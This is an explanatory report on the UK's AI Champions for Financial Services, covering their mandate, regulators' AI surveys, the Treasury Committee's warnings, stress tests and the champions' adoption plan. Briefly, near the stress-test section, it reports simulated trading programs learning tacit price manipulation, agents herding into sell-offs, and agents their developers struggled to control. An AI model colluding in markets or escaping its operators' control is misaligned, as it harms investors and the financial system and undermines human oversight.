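# The UK's AI Champions for Financial Services: Harriet Rees and Rohit Dhawan

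## The appointment and the bodies involved

The AI Champions for Financial Services are two unpaid advisers to the British government whose task is to promote the use of artificial intelligence in banking, insurance and investment. On 20 January 2026, the Treasury, the UK's finance ministry, appointed Harriet Rees and Rohit Dhawan. Rees is Starling Bank's group chief information officer, and Dhawan leads Lloyds Banking Group's work on AI and advanced analytics. Both kept their jobs. In July they published an adoption plan with ten recommendations, and in November the government reappointed them until the end of July 2027, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt extends appointment of Financial Services AI Champions*.

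The government uses "AI champion" to mean someone from industry whom ministers appoint to promote the use of AI in one sector. HM Treasury's announcement, *AI Champions appointed to help City safely seize AI opportunities*, describes the two posts as direct ministerial appointments, which ministers can make without an open competition. The champions report to the Economic Secretary to the Treasury, the minister for financial services, who in January was Lucy Rigby. Rigby wanted them to "turn rapid adoption into practical delivery". This meant looking for ways to speed up safe adoption and tackling the obstacles firms faced, while protecting consumers and financial stability. The Treasury set no numerical target, so any judgement of the champions' work has to rest on what they recommended and who acted on it.

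Rees joined Starling, an app-based bank without branches, in 2018 to found its data science practice. She now leads data, engineering, information security and product development. She is also responsible for operational resilience, the bank's ability to keep its services running when something breaks. Dhawan has run AI at Lloyds, one of Britain's largest retail banks, since 2024. He sets the group's strategy for AI, machine learning and analytics, and his teams include engineers, behavioural scientists and AI ethics specialists.

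Both were already known to the authorities. Rees co-chaired what the Treasury calls the Bank of England's AI Taskforce, though it belongs to the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, a body of firms and public authorities that the Bank co-chairs. The taskforce dates from 2024, when the rapid spread of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) raised worries about risks to the whole sector, according to the Bank. It has since published a review of baseline guidance for firms, covering subjects from risk management to contracts with outside suppliers.

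Both champions also sit on the AI Consortium, which the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set up in May 2025 to hear from the industry. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, chairs its quarterly meetings. The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the consortium's subjects in *The AI Revolution* (2026): dependence on a few outside model suppliers, the spread of AI into credit assessment and trading, the difficulty of explaining what generative AI produces, and the risk of AI speeding up contagion in financial markets. The champions' plan also addresses dependence on outside suppliers.

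Such connections help Rees and Dhawan, whose recommendations depend on regulators' cooperation. The connections also make them insiders, and both work for banks that the same regulators supervise. HM Treasury's *Financial Services AI Champions Terms of Reference* therefore require them to declare any conflicts of interest, manage these with a senior Treasury official, and withdraw from discussions or decisions in which they have a financial interest.

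### Where the post came from

The idea was a year old by then. Peter Kyle, the science secretary at the time, had commissioned the technology entrepreneur Matt Clifford to write a national plan for AI, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published on 13 January 2025 as the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Most of the plan concerns computing power, data, talent and the government's own use of AI. It mentions champions once, in a short passage on private companies. Recommendation 48, a single sentence, proposes "AI Sector Champions in key industries" such as life sciences, financial services and the creative industries. The champions would work with industry and government and "develop AI adoption plans".

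The original purpose of the post, as Clifford described it, was to write a plan, and Rees and Dhawan had done so by July 2026. His description does not cover what should happen to the plan once it is written, which is where most of the difficulty now lies.

Clifford's case for private-sector adoption relied on an estimate that AI could add £400 billion to the UK economy by 2030. In June 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Interim government response to the AI Champions' AI Adoption Plans* (2026) gave a much smaller range of £55 billion to £140 billion by the same year, based on OECD estimates. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they differ so much that neither is a good benchmark for judging a sector champion.

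The government accepted the idea the day Clifford's plan was published. It committed to appointing champions in sectors of its forthcoming Industrial Strategy, as SCL's *UK Government issues response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan* reported. The strategy identifies eight sectors that ministers expect to drive growth, including finance.

The Treasury followed with its own commitment in July 2025, in its *Financial Services Growth and Competitiveness Strategy*, a ten-year plan for the industry. Finance produces about 9% of British output and employs 1.2 million people, but the sector has not grown in real terms since 2010. Ministers partly blamed regulation that had controlled risk well but allowed too little growth. They also wanted Britain to become the world's most technologically advanced global financial centre. As one of their innovation measures, they promised "an AI Champion",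 in the singular, to speed up AI adoption, with a focus on asset management and wholesale services, insurance and reinsurance, and capital markets, including retail investment.

Everyday banking is missing from that list. Six months later the Treasury appointed two people to the post jointly, both from banks best known for everyday banking, and kept nearly the same list of priorities in their terms of reference. Much of the champions' work therefore had to concern insurers, fund managers and trading firms, whose uses of AI and regulatory worries can be quite different from a retail bank's.

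Other Industrial Strategy sectors also have AI champions, and by June 2026 there were eight in all, including Rees and Dhawan. The other six cover advanced manufacturing, clean energy, the creative industries, digital and technologies, life sciences, and professional and business services. They published their plans in June 2026 in *AI Champions AI Adoption Plans* (Dungey, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

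### Who makes the rules

Several public bodies share responsibility for financial regulation in Britain, and the champions belong to none of them.

The Treasury makes policy and prepares legislation. Its Economic Secretary, whom the industry usually calls the City minister after London's financial district, handles financial services. HM Treasury's profile, *The Rt Hon Lucy Rigby KC MP*, lists the sector's competitiveness and growth among the minister's duties, along with financial conduct and financial stability. The minister is therefore responsible both for helping the industry move faster and for addressing the risks of doing so, and the champions' instructions combine the same two aims.

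The post changed hands twice while the champions were at work. Rigby left on 14 May 2026 to become Chief Secretary to the Treasury, and Rachel Blake replaced her the same day, according to HM Treasury's *Economic Secretary to the Treasury*. Blake was in office when the champions published their adoption plan on 14 July. Angeloni (2026) reported in *Lucy Rigby re-appointed as City minister in Burnham government* that Rigby returned a week later, under the Chancellor John Healey in the government of a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. Rigby had chosen the champions and is now dealing with their recommendations.

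The FCA regulates how financial firms treat customers and behave in markets. It writes detailed rules and authorises firms to do business. Its powers mostly stop at the regulatory perimeter, the legal boundary between activities that need financial authorisation and those that do not.

The Bank of England is the UK's central bank and oversees the stability of the financial system. It also regulates financial market infrastructure, the systems that handle payments and trades. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank, supervises the soundness of individual banks and insurers, including whether they hold enough capital and whether their managers have the business under control.

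The FCA and the PRA both regulate banks such as Starling and Lloyds. A problem with a bank's AI system can concern either regulator or the wider Bank of England, depending on what goes wrong. If a chatbot misleads customers about their account charges, that is mainly a matter for the FCA. If a model underestimates how many mortgages will default, the PRA will be concerned because the bank may hold too little capital. If a dozen banks lose a service at the same time because they all use one supplier, the outage is a financial stability problem for the Bank.

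Some of the laws that govern AI in finance are not specific to finance, such as data protection law, which the Information Commissioner's Office enforces. The FCA coordinates with that office, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, formed in July 2020.

Ministers do not take the regulators' day-to-day decisions, but they can propose changes to the law, send the regulators letters about the government's priorities, and press them publicly. They can also cite the FCA's and the PRA's secondary objective to support growth and competitiveness. In the 2025 strategy, for example, the Chancellor asked the FCA to report back by the end of September on how it would address a complaint from asset managers and other wholesale firms. They had complained that an FCA rule meant for ordinary consumers was affecting businesses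 that never dealt with any. The Chancellor left the FCA to decide on the solution.

The champions can recommend changes to ministers or regulators and try to organise voluntary action by firms. Decisions about legislation, regulatory requirements and supervision stay with the government and the regulators, as Business Quarter's *Treasury extends financial services AI initiative* (2026) noted when the Treasury renewed the appointments.

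The Treasury Committee is the group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA. It published a critical report on AI in financial services on the day of the appointments.

### General rules, with no separate rulebook for AI

Britain has no separate set of financial rules for AI. When a bank uses an AI model for a task, it keeps the obligations it had when a clerk or a spreadsheet did the work. The FCA holds that its rules are not usually about particular technologies, so they apply however a firm chooses to operate.

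Latham & Watkins trace this to October 2022, when the Bank, the PRA and the FCA asked for public comment on the risks and benefits of AI and on how to regulate it. Respondents thought neither a regulatory definition of AI nor AI-specific obligations would help. They asked instead for frequently updated guidance from the regulators, examples of good practice, and better coordination between the regulators.

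In a March 2023 white paper, the government of the day proposed five principles for AI across the whole economy: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people should be able to challenge a harmful decision. It then asked regulators to explain how they would apply these principles in their own fields. In April 2024 the FCA and the PRA both replied that their existing rules were broadly sufficient, and the FCA matched each principle to parts of its handbook.

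Those papers came from the Conservative government that lost office in July 2024. Labour has neither endorsed nor revisited them, though its policy has been broadly similar. The FCA said its approach would evolve with the speed, scale and complexity of AI. Latham & Watkins read this as a sign that the FCA might one day write AI-specific rules.

General rules do not go out of date with each new model, but they leave firms to work out what a broad duty requires of a particular system. Three sets of rules matter most.

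Under the FCA's Consumer Duty, firms have to work towards good results for their retail customers. A firm would therefore struggle to defend a harmful automated decision by showing that the software had run as designed.

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a financial firm. The regulators must approve people before they take up the most senior roles. In the 2025 strategy, HM Treasury proposed changes that would let the regulators cut the number of roles needing prior approval by around 40% on average at banks and insurers, though a person would still be accountable for AI.

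Model risk management is the set of checks a firm makes so that errors in its models do not cause harm. The PRA sets out what it expects of banks in supervisory statement SS1/23. "Model" here includes the statistical formulas that banks have used for decades as well as newer AI systems.

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide overdraft applications, and after some months the system starts rejecting people who could comfortably afford the credit. The Consumer Duty requires the bank to look at what is happening to those customers, however accurate the system is on average. The senior managers regime makes a named executive accountable for the part of the business that uses the system. Under good model risk management, staff would have tested the system before launch and monitored its decisions afterwards to catch the change early. The same would apply to a traditional scoring formula, but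 with AI it is harder to decide how much testing is enough and how well the executive must understand a system whose own developers cannot fully explain its decisions.

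## How much AI British finance uses, and what MPs warned

About every two years, the Bank of England and the FCA ask financial firms how they use AI. The Bank published the fourth and latest round, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The champions had published their adoption plan three months earlier, so the answers provide a baseline for the industry but little evidence of the champions' effect on it. If the regulators keep to this schedule, the next round will come in 2028, after the champions' appointments have ended.

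### The 2026 survey

DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reported that the regulators heard from 196 firms, including banks, insurers and investment firms. Only 105 completed the full survey, which contained the detailed questions about AI agents, systems that take a series of actions towards a goal. The figures that have attracted most attention therefore come from about a hundred firms.

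When the survey opened, the lawyer Whittaker (2026) noted in *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* that it was voluntary and that firms of every kind could reply. The FCA regulates tens of thousands of firms, so a conventional response rate would be tiny and mean little. Firms that don't use AI also have less reason to fill in a long form about it, and the answers are self-reported. The Bank and the FCA present the results as evidence about the firms that took part, not as a full picture of the industry.

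Subject to those limits, 86% of the 196 firms said they use AI. Generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported. Operations and IT was the largest area of use, with about 31% of systems, so much of this AI is not visible to customers.

Of the 105 firms that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to do so within a year. The regulators also asked how much the agents are allowed to do on their own, and a firm could give more than one answer because it might run several agents under different rules.

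| What the firm's agents may do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support a decision that a person makes | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 is two firms. The *Financial Times* also reported both figures, 80% and 2%, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 relayed its coverage in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Both are accurate, but the 80% is easy to misread because it includes firms whose agents only gather material or suggest an answer for an employee to accept or reject. Many people would call such a system an assistant. The 46% whose agents carry out actions is a better guide to how many firms have handed over any work to agents.

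The most common agents help staff with office tasks or write software. Only 16% of firms use agents to communicate with customers automatically, rising to 34% when plans for the coming year are included. No more than 9% use agents, or plan to within the year, to execute trades, start payments or approve an outcome for a customer. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to 凤凰网. Much of the public argument about AI agents in finance concerns these sensitive tasks, but hardly any of the responding firms use agents for them yet.

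Cyberattacks worried respondents more than any other risk to the financial system. Fifty-seven percent rated the current risk of attackers exploiting AI-related cyber threats on a large scale as high or severe, and 80% gave the same rating for the next one to three years. Research by the two regulators also found that 88% of responding firms expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI, the most capable models, to have a moderate or high impact on their own risks within two years, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026).

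DIGIT reported that 94% of firms that answered in full had firmwide policies, principles or standards for AI, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and about the same share reviewed their systems periodically. This gap is worrying because firms can't tell from a policy that a system's decisions have begun to go wrong.

### Reliance on suppliers

Outside suppliers provided 39% of the AI systems that firms reported in 2026, and 53% of those that firms classed as highly material, meaning the most important to their business.

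In 2024, suppliers provided 33% of the AI systems that firms used and 35% of the highly material ones, meaning the most important. Two years later, those shares had risen to 39% and 53%. The most likely explanation is that a few technology companies make the strongest generative models, and a bank that wants one for important work can hardly build its own.

The three largest providers of cloud services and computing power accounted for 79% of the relationships firms reported with providers of this kind. The figure does not measure how much work each provider does or how quickly a bank could switch to another, but it gives some idea of how many firms could lose a service at once.

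Only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems, and 81% relied mainly on assurances from the supplier, according to 凤凰网. Information security and operational resilience were major constraints on using outside AI for 40% of firms, and 34% named the difficulty of seeing how the systems work. Under the regulators' rules, a bank remains responsible for a system it has bought, so an executive may have to answer for a model that the bank has never been able to examine properly.

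### What changed from 2022 to 2026

AI use has risen in every survey round. In 2022, 58% of responding firms used AI and 14% planned to, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). In 2024, 75% used it and 10% planned to, and by 2026 the share using it had reached 86%.

The regulators caution against reading these numbers as a single trend, because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed. The 2024 survey covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*, and the 2026 survey covered 196. The 2022 survey asked about machine learning, in which a system learns patterns from data, while the 2026 survey also asked about generative AI and agents. A firm whose only AI is a writing assistant for its staff counts as a user in 2026, but few such products were on sale in 2022.

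The shift towards generative AI is probably better established than the rise in overall AI use. In 2024, foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which most generative AI depends, accounted for 17% of uses. Two years later, generative AI accounted for 56% of systems. The two categories do not match exactly, but no plausible difference in definition would explain such a large gap.

Dependence on suppliers has also grown in each round. Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI* noted that third parties provided 17% of AI uses in 2022 and a third in 2024. The three largest cloud providers had 73% of reported cloud relationships in 2024, so concentration was already high before the latest increase.

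In 2024, nearly half of the firms using AI said they only partly understood their AI systems, and the 24% figure for supplied systems in 2026 gives no reason to think the problem has gone away.

The headline figure of 86% would be a poor measure of the champions' success, because it has little room to rise and was already high before the Treasury created their post. The proportion of firms that monitor their systems, or the number of smaller firms that use AI, would be more informative.

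### Why another official survey found 21%

When ministers appointed the champions, the latest figures from the Bank of England and the FCA showed that 75% of financial firms were using AI. But in early 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology found that only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted it, compared with 16% across the economy. Rees and Dhawan cite both surveys in the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* (2026).

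The surveys covered different populations. The government's survey covered businesses across the economy, most of which are small. Its category also includes estate agents and letting agencies, which the Bank and the FCA do not survey. Across the economy, large firms were more than twice as likely as small ones to use AI, so the mix of firm sizes in a sample strongly affects the result.

For example, suppose a country has 1,000 financial firms, 50 large and 950 small. AI is used by 45 of the large firms and 165 of the small ones. The country's statistics office counts every firm. Its financial regulator sends out a voluntary survey and gets 40 replies, mostly from large firms with compliance departments that are used to filling in forms.

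| | All firms | Of these, using AI | Firms that reply | Of these, using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 50 | 45 | 30 | 27 |
| Small | 950 | 165 | 10 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 210 (21%) | 40 | 30 (75%) |

The statistics office reports that 21% of firms use AI and the regulator reports 75%, and neither has made a mistake. Nearly all of the gap comes from firm size. Large firms are 5% of the country's firms but three quarters of those that reply to the regulator's survey. Self-selection explains a little of it, since three of the ten small firms that reply use AI, compared with about 17% of all small firms. If only two of the ten had used it, the regulator's figure would still have been 72.5%.

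If each large firm employs 2,000 people and each small one employs ten, 84% of the country's financial workers are at a firm that uses AI. The regulator's 75% is therefore the closer of the two figures for estimating how many employees or customers AI might affect, while 21% is better for estimating how many businesses have yet to start using it.

The real surveys may also define AI differently, so size may not explain the whole gap between them. But the example shows why the champions could call finance an early adopter and still have many firms left to persuade. Neither number measures how much a firm does with AI, since a bank with 200 systems and a broker with one chatbot each count as one user.

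### What the Treasury Committee warned

The champions' task assumes that British finance could use more AI. The MPs on the Treasury Committee were more concerned about whether the authorities were keeping up with the AI already in use. They began their inquiry in February 2025 and published their report, *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, on 20 January 2026. Their witnesses included Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole.

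The MPs accepted that AI could benefit customers, but described several ways it could hurt them. A lender or insurer may be unable to explain why its system refused someone, which makes the refusal hard to challenge. Insurers that use AI to tailor products more finely may end up excluding the people who cost the most to cover, who are often already disadvantaged. Criminals can use AI to commit fraud. People may also act on financial advice from a chatbot that no financial regulator supervises.

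Other dangers concerned the financial system as a whole. Banks depend on a small group of American technology companies for AI and cloud services, and AI can make cyberattacks easier. The committee also heard that trading systems might herd, all buying or selling together. If ten funds use AI agents built on similar models and fed similar data, a 3% fall in a price could lead every agent to sell. Selling may be sensible for any one fund, but ten sales at once push the price down further, which gives every agent a reason to sell again. People herd too, but similar software might do it faster and more uniformly.

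The committee's main criticism was that the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA were taking a "wait and see" approach that exposed the public and the financial system to potentially serious harm. Its chair, the Labour MP Meg Hillier, was not confident that the system was ready for a major AI incident.

Its main recommendations were specific enough to check:

- The Bank and the FCA should run AI-specific stress tests, to help firms prepare for market shocks that automated systems set off.
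- By the end of 2026 the FCA should publish detailed guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on how far senior managers should understand the AI systems for which they are responsible, as BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reported.
- By the same date the Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties, which would bring them under the financial regulators' oversight. The Financial Policy Committee should watch progress and, if necessary, use its formal power to make recommendations to the Treasury.

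The request for guidance addresses a weakness in Britain's general rules, which firms must interpret for themselves. A cautious firm may avoid a useful system that a bolder one adopts on its own reading of the rules. The committee and the champions had similar interests here, since clearer guidance could protect customers and speed up adoption.

### How the three authorities replied

The Treasury Committee published the replies on 16 April 2026 in *AI in financial services* (2026). All three bodies rejected the "wait and see" label, as Wiles (2026) reported in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism*. They argued that their rules already covered AI and that they would intervene in proportion to the risk.

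The authorities and the MPs disagreed partly about what counts as acting. The authorities pointed to rules in force, supervision and research, which by their standard amounted to a great deal of action. The MPs wanted them to use those rules and powers in ways that firms could see, such as publishing a guide, completing a test or designating a supplier, and by that standard there was not much to show by April.

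The Treasury agreed that AI offered large opportunities and that someone had to manage the risks, but it disputed that the framework was ineffective. It said regulated firms must already manage the risks that technology creates for consumers and financial stability. On critical third parties, the Treasury offered less than the committee had asked for. Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* quoted Rigby as saying that officials were gathering evidence on "a number of potential designations" and that she expected to make initial decisions during the year. This did not commit the Treasury to designating all the major providers by the end of the year.

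The FCA said AI was changing so fast that it had "steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance", but it agreed to share examples of good practice to help firms apply the existing rules. Examples are quicker to update than formal guidance, but each shows what one firm did in one situation, so they may give less certainty to a firm with a different system.

The FCA also described its existing work, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). Its Supercharged Sandbox gives firms data, software and computing power to test AI. Its Mills Review was studying how AI might change retail finance into the 2030s. The FCA supported the government's plan to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act, though that law covers online harms and would not make a chatbot an authorised financial adviser.

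Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, defended the Bank in detail in a letter to the committee, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). Breeden cited work that began before the MPs reported. In April 2025 the Financial Policy Committee had named four areas to watch: AI in the core decisions of banks and insurers, AI in financial markets, the operational risks of relying on AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. The industry taskforce that Rees co-chaired had published two severe but plausible scenarios of cyberattacks using AI that firms could use to test their defences. It had also agreed a model for dividing responsibility for security between AI suppliers and financial firms.

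Breeden also cited the industry's support for the PRA's flexible approach. In discussions, the Bank had asked smaller and larger British banks, global banks and insurers what was holding them back. Their support is useful evidence that the rules are workable, but weaker evidence that the rules protect people, because regulated firms have an interest in flexibility and the discussions did not include customers.

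In April she judged that financial firms had not yet adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk could grow quickly. The Financial Policy Committee had asked the Bank and the FCA to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

The replies already looked less reassuring by the time they were published. About a week earlier, the AI company Anthropic had launched Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and British banks were discussing it with regulators and security agencies. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, said Anthropic might have found a way to "crack the whole cyber risk world open", according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Hillier gave the Bank some credit for "grasping the nettle" but said she was perplexed by the Treasury's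 "apparent inertia" over suppliers.

### Stress tests since the committee's report

In a stress test, the authorities imagine a bad event and work out how firms or markets would cope with it. In the best-known kind, they check whether a bank would have enough capital to survive a recession. An AI stress test could mean several other things, and the Bank's answer to the committee depends on which is meant.

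Breeden agreed that stress tests were valuable for AI, particularly because nobody knows how quickly the technology will develop. She said the Bank was working through different ways AI could affect the economy and financial markets and would use these scenarios in its wider stress testing, but she did not promise a separate AI test. The Bank would also add AI to its cyber and operational tests, she said.

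Work on cyber and operational resilience has moved furthest. The Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test, as Business Quarter reported in November. It will test how individual firms and the wider sector respond to an AI-related disruption and restore their services. The Bank is also updating CBEST, which tests firms' security using intelligence about real attackers, to reflect what attackers can now do.

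The authorities and the industry have already made some preparations. In July the Bank set up a forum where regulators, the Treasury, the National Cyber Security Centre and firms with access to advanced models share what they learn about threats and defences. In October the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group ran an industry-wide exercise simulating trouble at a global cloud provider. The authorities planned another exercise for December to practise coordinating during several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI. They are also consulting until 26 February 2027 on cybersecurity guidance that would explain existing requirements without adding new rules.

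All of this addresses attacks and outages. The committee had also asked for a test of firms' readiness for market shocks set off by AI, and there has been less progress on that. The Bank's main tool for this is the system-wide exploratory scenario, which examines how banks, insurers, funds and other investors affect one another under strain. Testing each bank alone would miss the herding problem, because the damage comes from many firms reacting at the same time.

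The Bank is running only its second exercise of this kind, on private markets, and expects to finish in 2027. In the scenario, a severe global shock hits the valuations of AI companies and holds back the technology's development. This tests what happens to lenders and investors if the AI boom falters, but not what happens if AI agents all sell the same asset. AI was among the options for the next exercise, but the Bank had not made a decision by October, according to unnamed people quoted in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

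Breeden wrote that the Bank and foreign authorities were developing simulations of AI trading agents to find out when the agents begin to act alike and make a bad situation worse. They might also explore what goals a firm should give its agents so that the pursuit of profit does not destabilise the market. Researchers at the Wharton School, an American business school, have simulated a related danger, in which trading programs that never communicated could still learn, by repeatedly responding to each other, to behave in ways that amounted to manipulating prices.

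A simulation of invented traders can show that herding is possible and suggest what might prevent it. To find out whether a particular British fund could meet its obligations during such an episode, the Bank would need firms to work through the scenario with their own positions, as they do in a stress test.

There may still be time, since few of the firms in the survey expect to let agents execute trades within a year. But the Bank's tone has changed since April. In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, the Financial Policy Committee described cyber and operational risks as a more prominent threat to stability, citing more sophisticated agents and recent incidents in which developers had struggled to control them. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee also warned that agents responding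 to similar information could amplify market swings and drain markets of ready cash. As of early December 2026, the Bank had scheduled a test for an AI-related disruption to services but had not committed to one for a market shock caused by AI agents.

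## The champions' mandate and the plan they wrote

HM Treasury's *AI Champions*, which sets out the terms of reference for Rees and Dhawan, gives them the broad aim to "act as a catalyst for the safe and innovative adoption of AI" in finance. They talk to firms, regulators and others with a stake, then advise Treasury ministers and officials on where AI could help the industry grow and what to do about it. The terms give them no budget, and no firm or regulator has to follow their advice.

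They also have no dedicated secretariat. Treasury policy teams offer "reasonable facilitation and support", and the Treasury pays expenses, though it does not expect large ones. Matthew Cornford, the Treasury's director of financial services, is their sponsor and meets them at least once a quarter. The original term ran from 20 January to 30 September 2026, so this guaranteed only two or three meetings. The champions had about eight months to study the whole industry while doing demanding executive jobs.

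The request for a plan comes from Matt Clifford's original recommendation, which the Treasury cites only as background. The terms do not include that request or specify who should act on the champions' advice once ministers have it.

The Economic Secretary appoints the champions, but the Chancellor must agree to any extension and can end the appointments for misconduct or unfitness. A champion who wants an extension therefore depends on the head of the department they advise. Many government advisers are in the same position, but it qualifies the Treasury's description of these two as independent.

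Their four priorities, which closely follow the Treasury's 2025 strategy, are insurance and reinsurance, capital markets, retail investment, and asset management and wholesale services. In January, Payment Expert's *UK government recruits Lloyds and Starling execs for AI strategy* (2026) had introduced the appointees as "two of the banking sector's most advanced AI operators", which might have led its readers to expect a plan for banks.

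### How Rees and Dhawan prepared the plan

Rees and Dhawan consulted firms, regulators and trade bodies, and grouped what they heard into five themes: regulatory clarity, the regulatory perimeter, resilience and dependence on foreign technology, skills, and payments by AI agents. In the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*, they often report what "firms" told them but do not list or count the firms, so a reader can't tell how many complained that the regulators' testing schemes were hard to get into. Their description of whom they consulted does not mention consumer groups.

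One participant, the technology trade association techUK, described its part in a 2026 commentary with the same title as the plan, *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. It spoke to the champions while preparing its own report on AI agents in finance, which it launched on 24 June with examples from members such as Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and IBM. Companies raised the idea of a shared assurance scheme for AI suppliers in those discussions, and the champions later recommended one.

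Treasury officials and regulators helped the champions identify the barriers and develop the recommendations, according to the Treasury's introduction to Rees and Dhawan's *AI Adoption Plan* (2026). Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor, told the government's AI Adoption Summit that she would publish the plan with her Mansion House speech, the Chancellor's annual address to the City (*Chancellor Rachel Reeves speech at the AI Adoption Summit*). The summit took place on 8 June, according to techUK's *Chancellor’s AI Adoption Summit and Government’s AI Adoption Package*. The plan came out on 14 July.

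Working this way made rejection unlikely, since officials knew the recommendations in advance. It probably also discouraged the champions from proposing things that the Treasury or the regulators would have refused. Several of the ten recommendations build on work that others had started, including a Treasury consultation on payments and an existing agreement on skills. This makes the plan more practical, but makes it harder to tell what would have happened without the champions.

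### The ten recommendations

The champions gave each recommendation a priority and named the bodies that should act. The last column of the table shows how much choice those bodies have.

| Recommendation | Who should act | Priority | Is action voluntary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Make regulators' expectations clearer and their support easier to use | FCA, PRA, Information Commissioner's Office and other regulators | High | Regulators decide |
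| 2. Review advice-like answers from general-purpose chatbots | FCA, then the FCA and the government | High | The FCA decides |
| 3. Agree wording that shows customers which AI services are regulated | Firms | High | Yes |
| 4. Speed up oversight of critical AI and cloud suppliers | Treasury, Bank of England, PRA and FCA | High | The Treasury decides; suppliers it designates must comply |
| 5. Share lessons from AI incidents and near misses | Firms, perhaps through the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group | Medium | Yes |
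| 6. Set up an assurance scheme for outside AI systems | Firms, perhaps through the same group | Medium | Yes, at least at first |
| 7. Bring more firms into the Financial Services Skills Compact | Treasury and the Financial Services Skills Commission | High | Yes, for firms |
| 8. Explore an AI skills plan for the whole sector | Treasury, with firms | High | The Treasury decides |
| 9. Make it easier to recruit AI specialists from abroad | Treasury and Home Office | Medium | The government decides |
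| 10. Build a trust framework for agentic payments | Firms first, with the government and regulators | High | Yes for industry standards; legislation may follow |

Seven of the ten are rated high priority, three medium and none low, so the ratings don't help much in deciding what to do first. The champions gave no deadlines, costs or numerical targets. For the assurance standards, they asked only that work happen "as soon as possible".

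Some of the champions' recommendations are worded so loosely that they could be met by discussion alone, without changing anything. Regulators should "consider what more they can do" to support firms, the industry should "explore developing" a form of words for customers, and the Treasury should "explore the development of" a skills plan. The recommendation on chatbots is firmer because it calls for the FCA to carry out a comprehensive review, and it will be clear whether the FCA has done so.

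Outside the numbered list, the plan also makes three suggestions to the government as a whole: more partnerships between industry and universities, a clearer strategy on British-controlled AI, and a taskforce on AI risks that could spread between sectors such as energy, telecoms and finance. The champions called these "considerations", so they don't belong in a count of how many recommendations the government has delivered.

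### How much the plan covers the four priority areas

Retail investment is the only part of financial services that the plan addresses directly. The champions discuss people who ask chatbots about savings, investments and retirement, and two of their recommendations would affect how people get such help. The plan never names insurance, reinsurance, capital markets, asset management or wholesale services. It mentions banks twice, first as customers of large foreign technology companies and then as firms that cannot offer the help that a chatbot gives freely.

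The general recommendations would still help the missing areas. An insurer needs trained staff and reliable suppliers as much as a bank does, and a fund manager could use a clear guide to the regulators' expectations. The champions may have decided to address problems common to everyone first.

But some problems in the priority areas are not shared by everyone. The Treasury Committee had warned in January that insurers could use AI to price some customers out of cover, and that trading systems could all sell at the same time. None of the champions' recommendations deals with either danger. The champions asked regulators to explain how existing rules apply to AI, and cited SS1/23, the PRA's statement for banks, as their example for model risk management.

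They said they left out trading agents because they wanted near-term results. They considered only agents that make payments, which they described as a practical "proxy" for other autonomous financial systems. The comparison is useful for questions such as who is liable when an agent makes a mistake, or how a firm proves that a customer gave consent. But it fails for herding, because prices don't collapse when a thousand people's agents all buy groceries at the same moment. The plan should have addressed herding, since capital markets were one of its four priorities.

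Material was available to fill the omission, since techUK's June report included live uses of AI in both insurance and capital markets. The plan directly covers one priority area from the terms of reference and addresses the others only through industry-wide recommendations.

### What the government accepted

The government published a short statement on the same day as Rees and Dhawan's report. In it, the government welcomed the plan, said it "accepts the recommendations for government", and promised to work with regulators and industry on the next steps.

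Some readers missed the last two words of that phrase. The law firm Stevens & Bolton told clients in *AI Adoption Plan* (2026) that the government had accepted "all recommendations", and Freshfields, another law firm, also left out the qualification in a note on the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*. The omission matters because much of the plan concerns bodies that the government does not control.

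Ministers have tasks under recommendations 2, 4, 7, 8, 9 and 10. Recommendation 1 also includes a request for the government to keep supporting cooperation between regulators and to invest in computing infrastructure. Recommendations 3 and 5 depend on firms, so the government's acceptance of them changes nothing. The same is true of recommendation 6 unless the authorities later decide to make the assurance scheme official.

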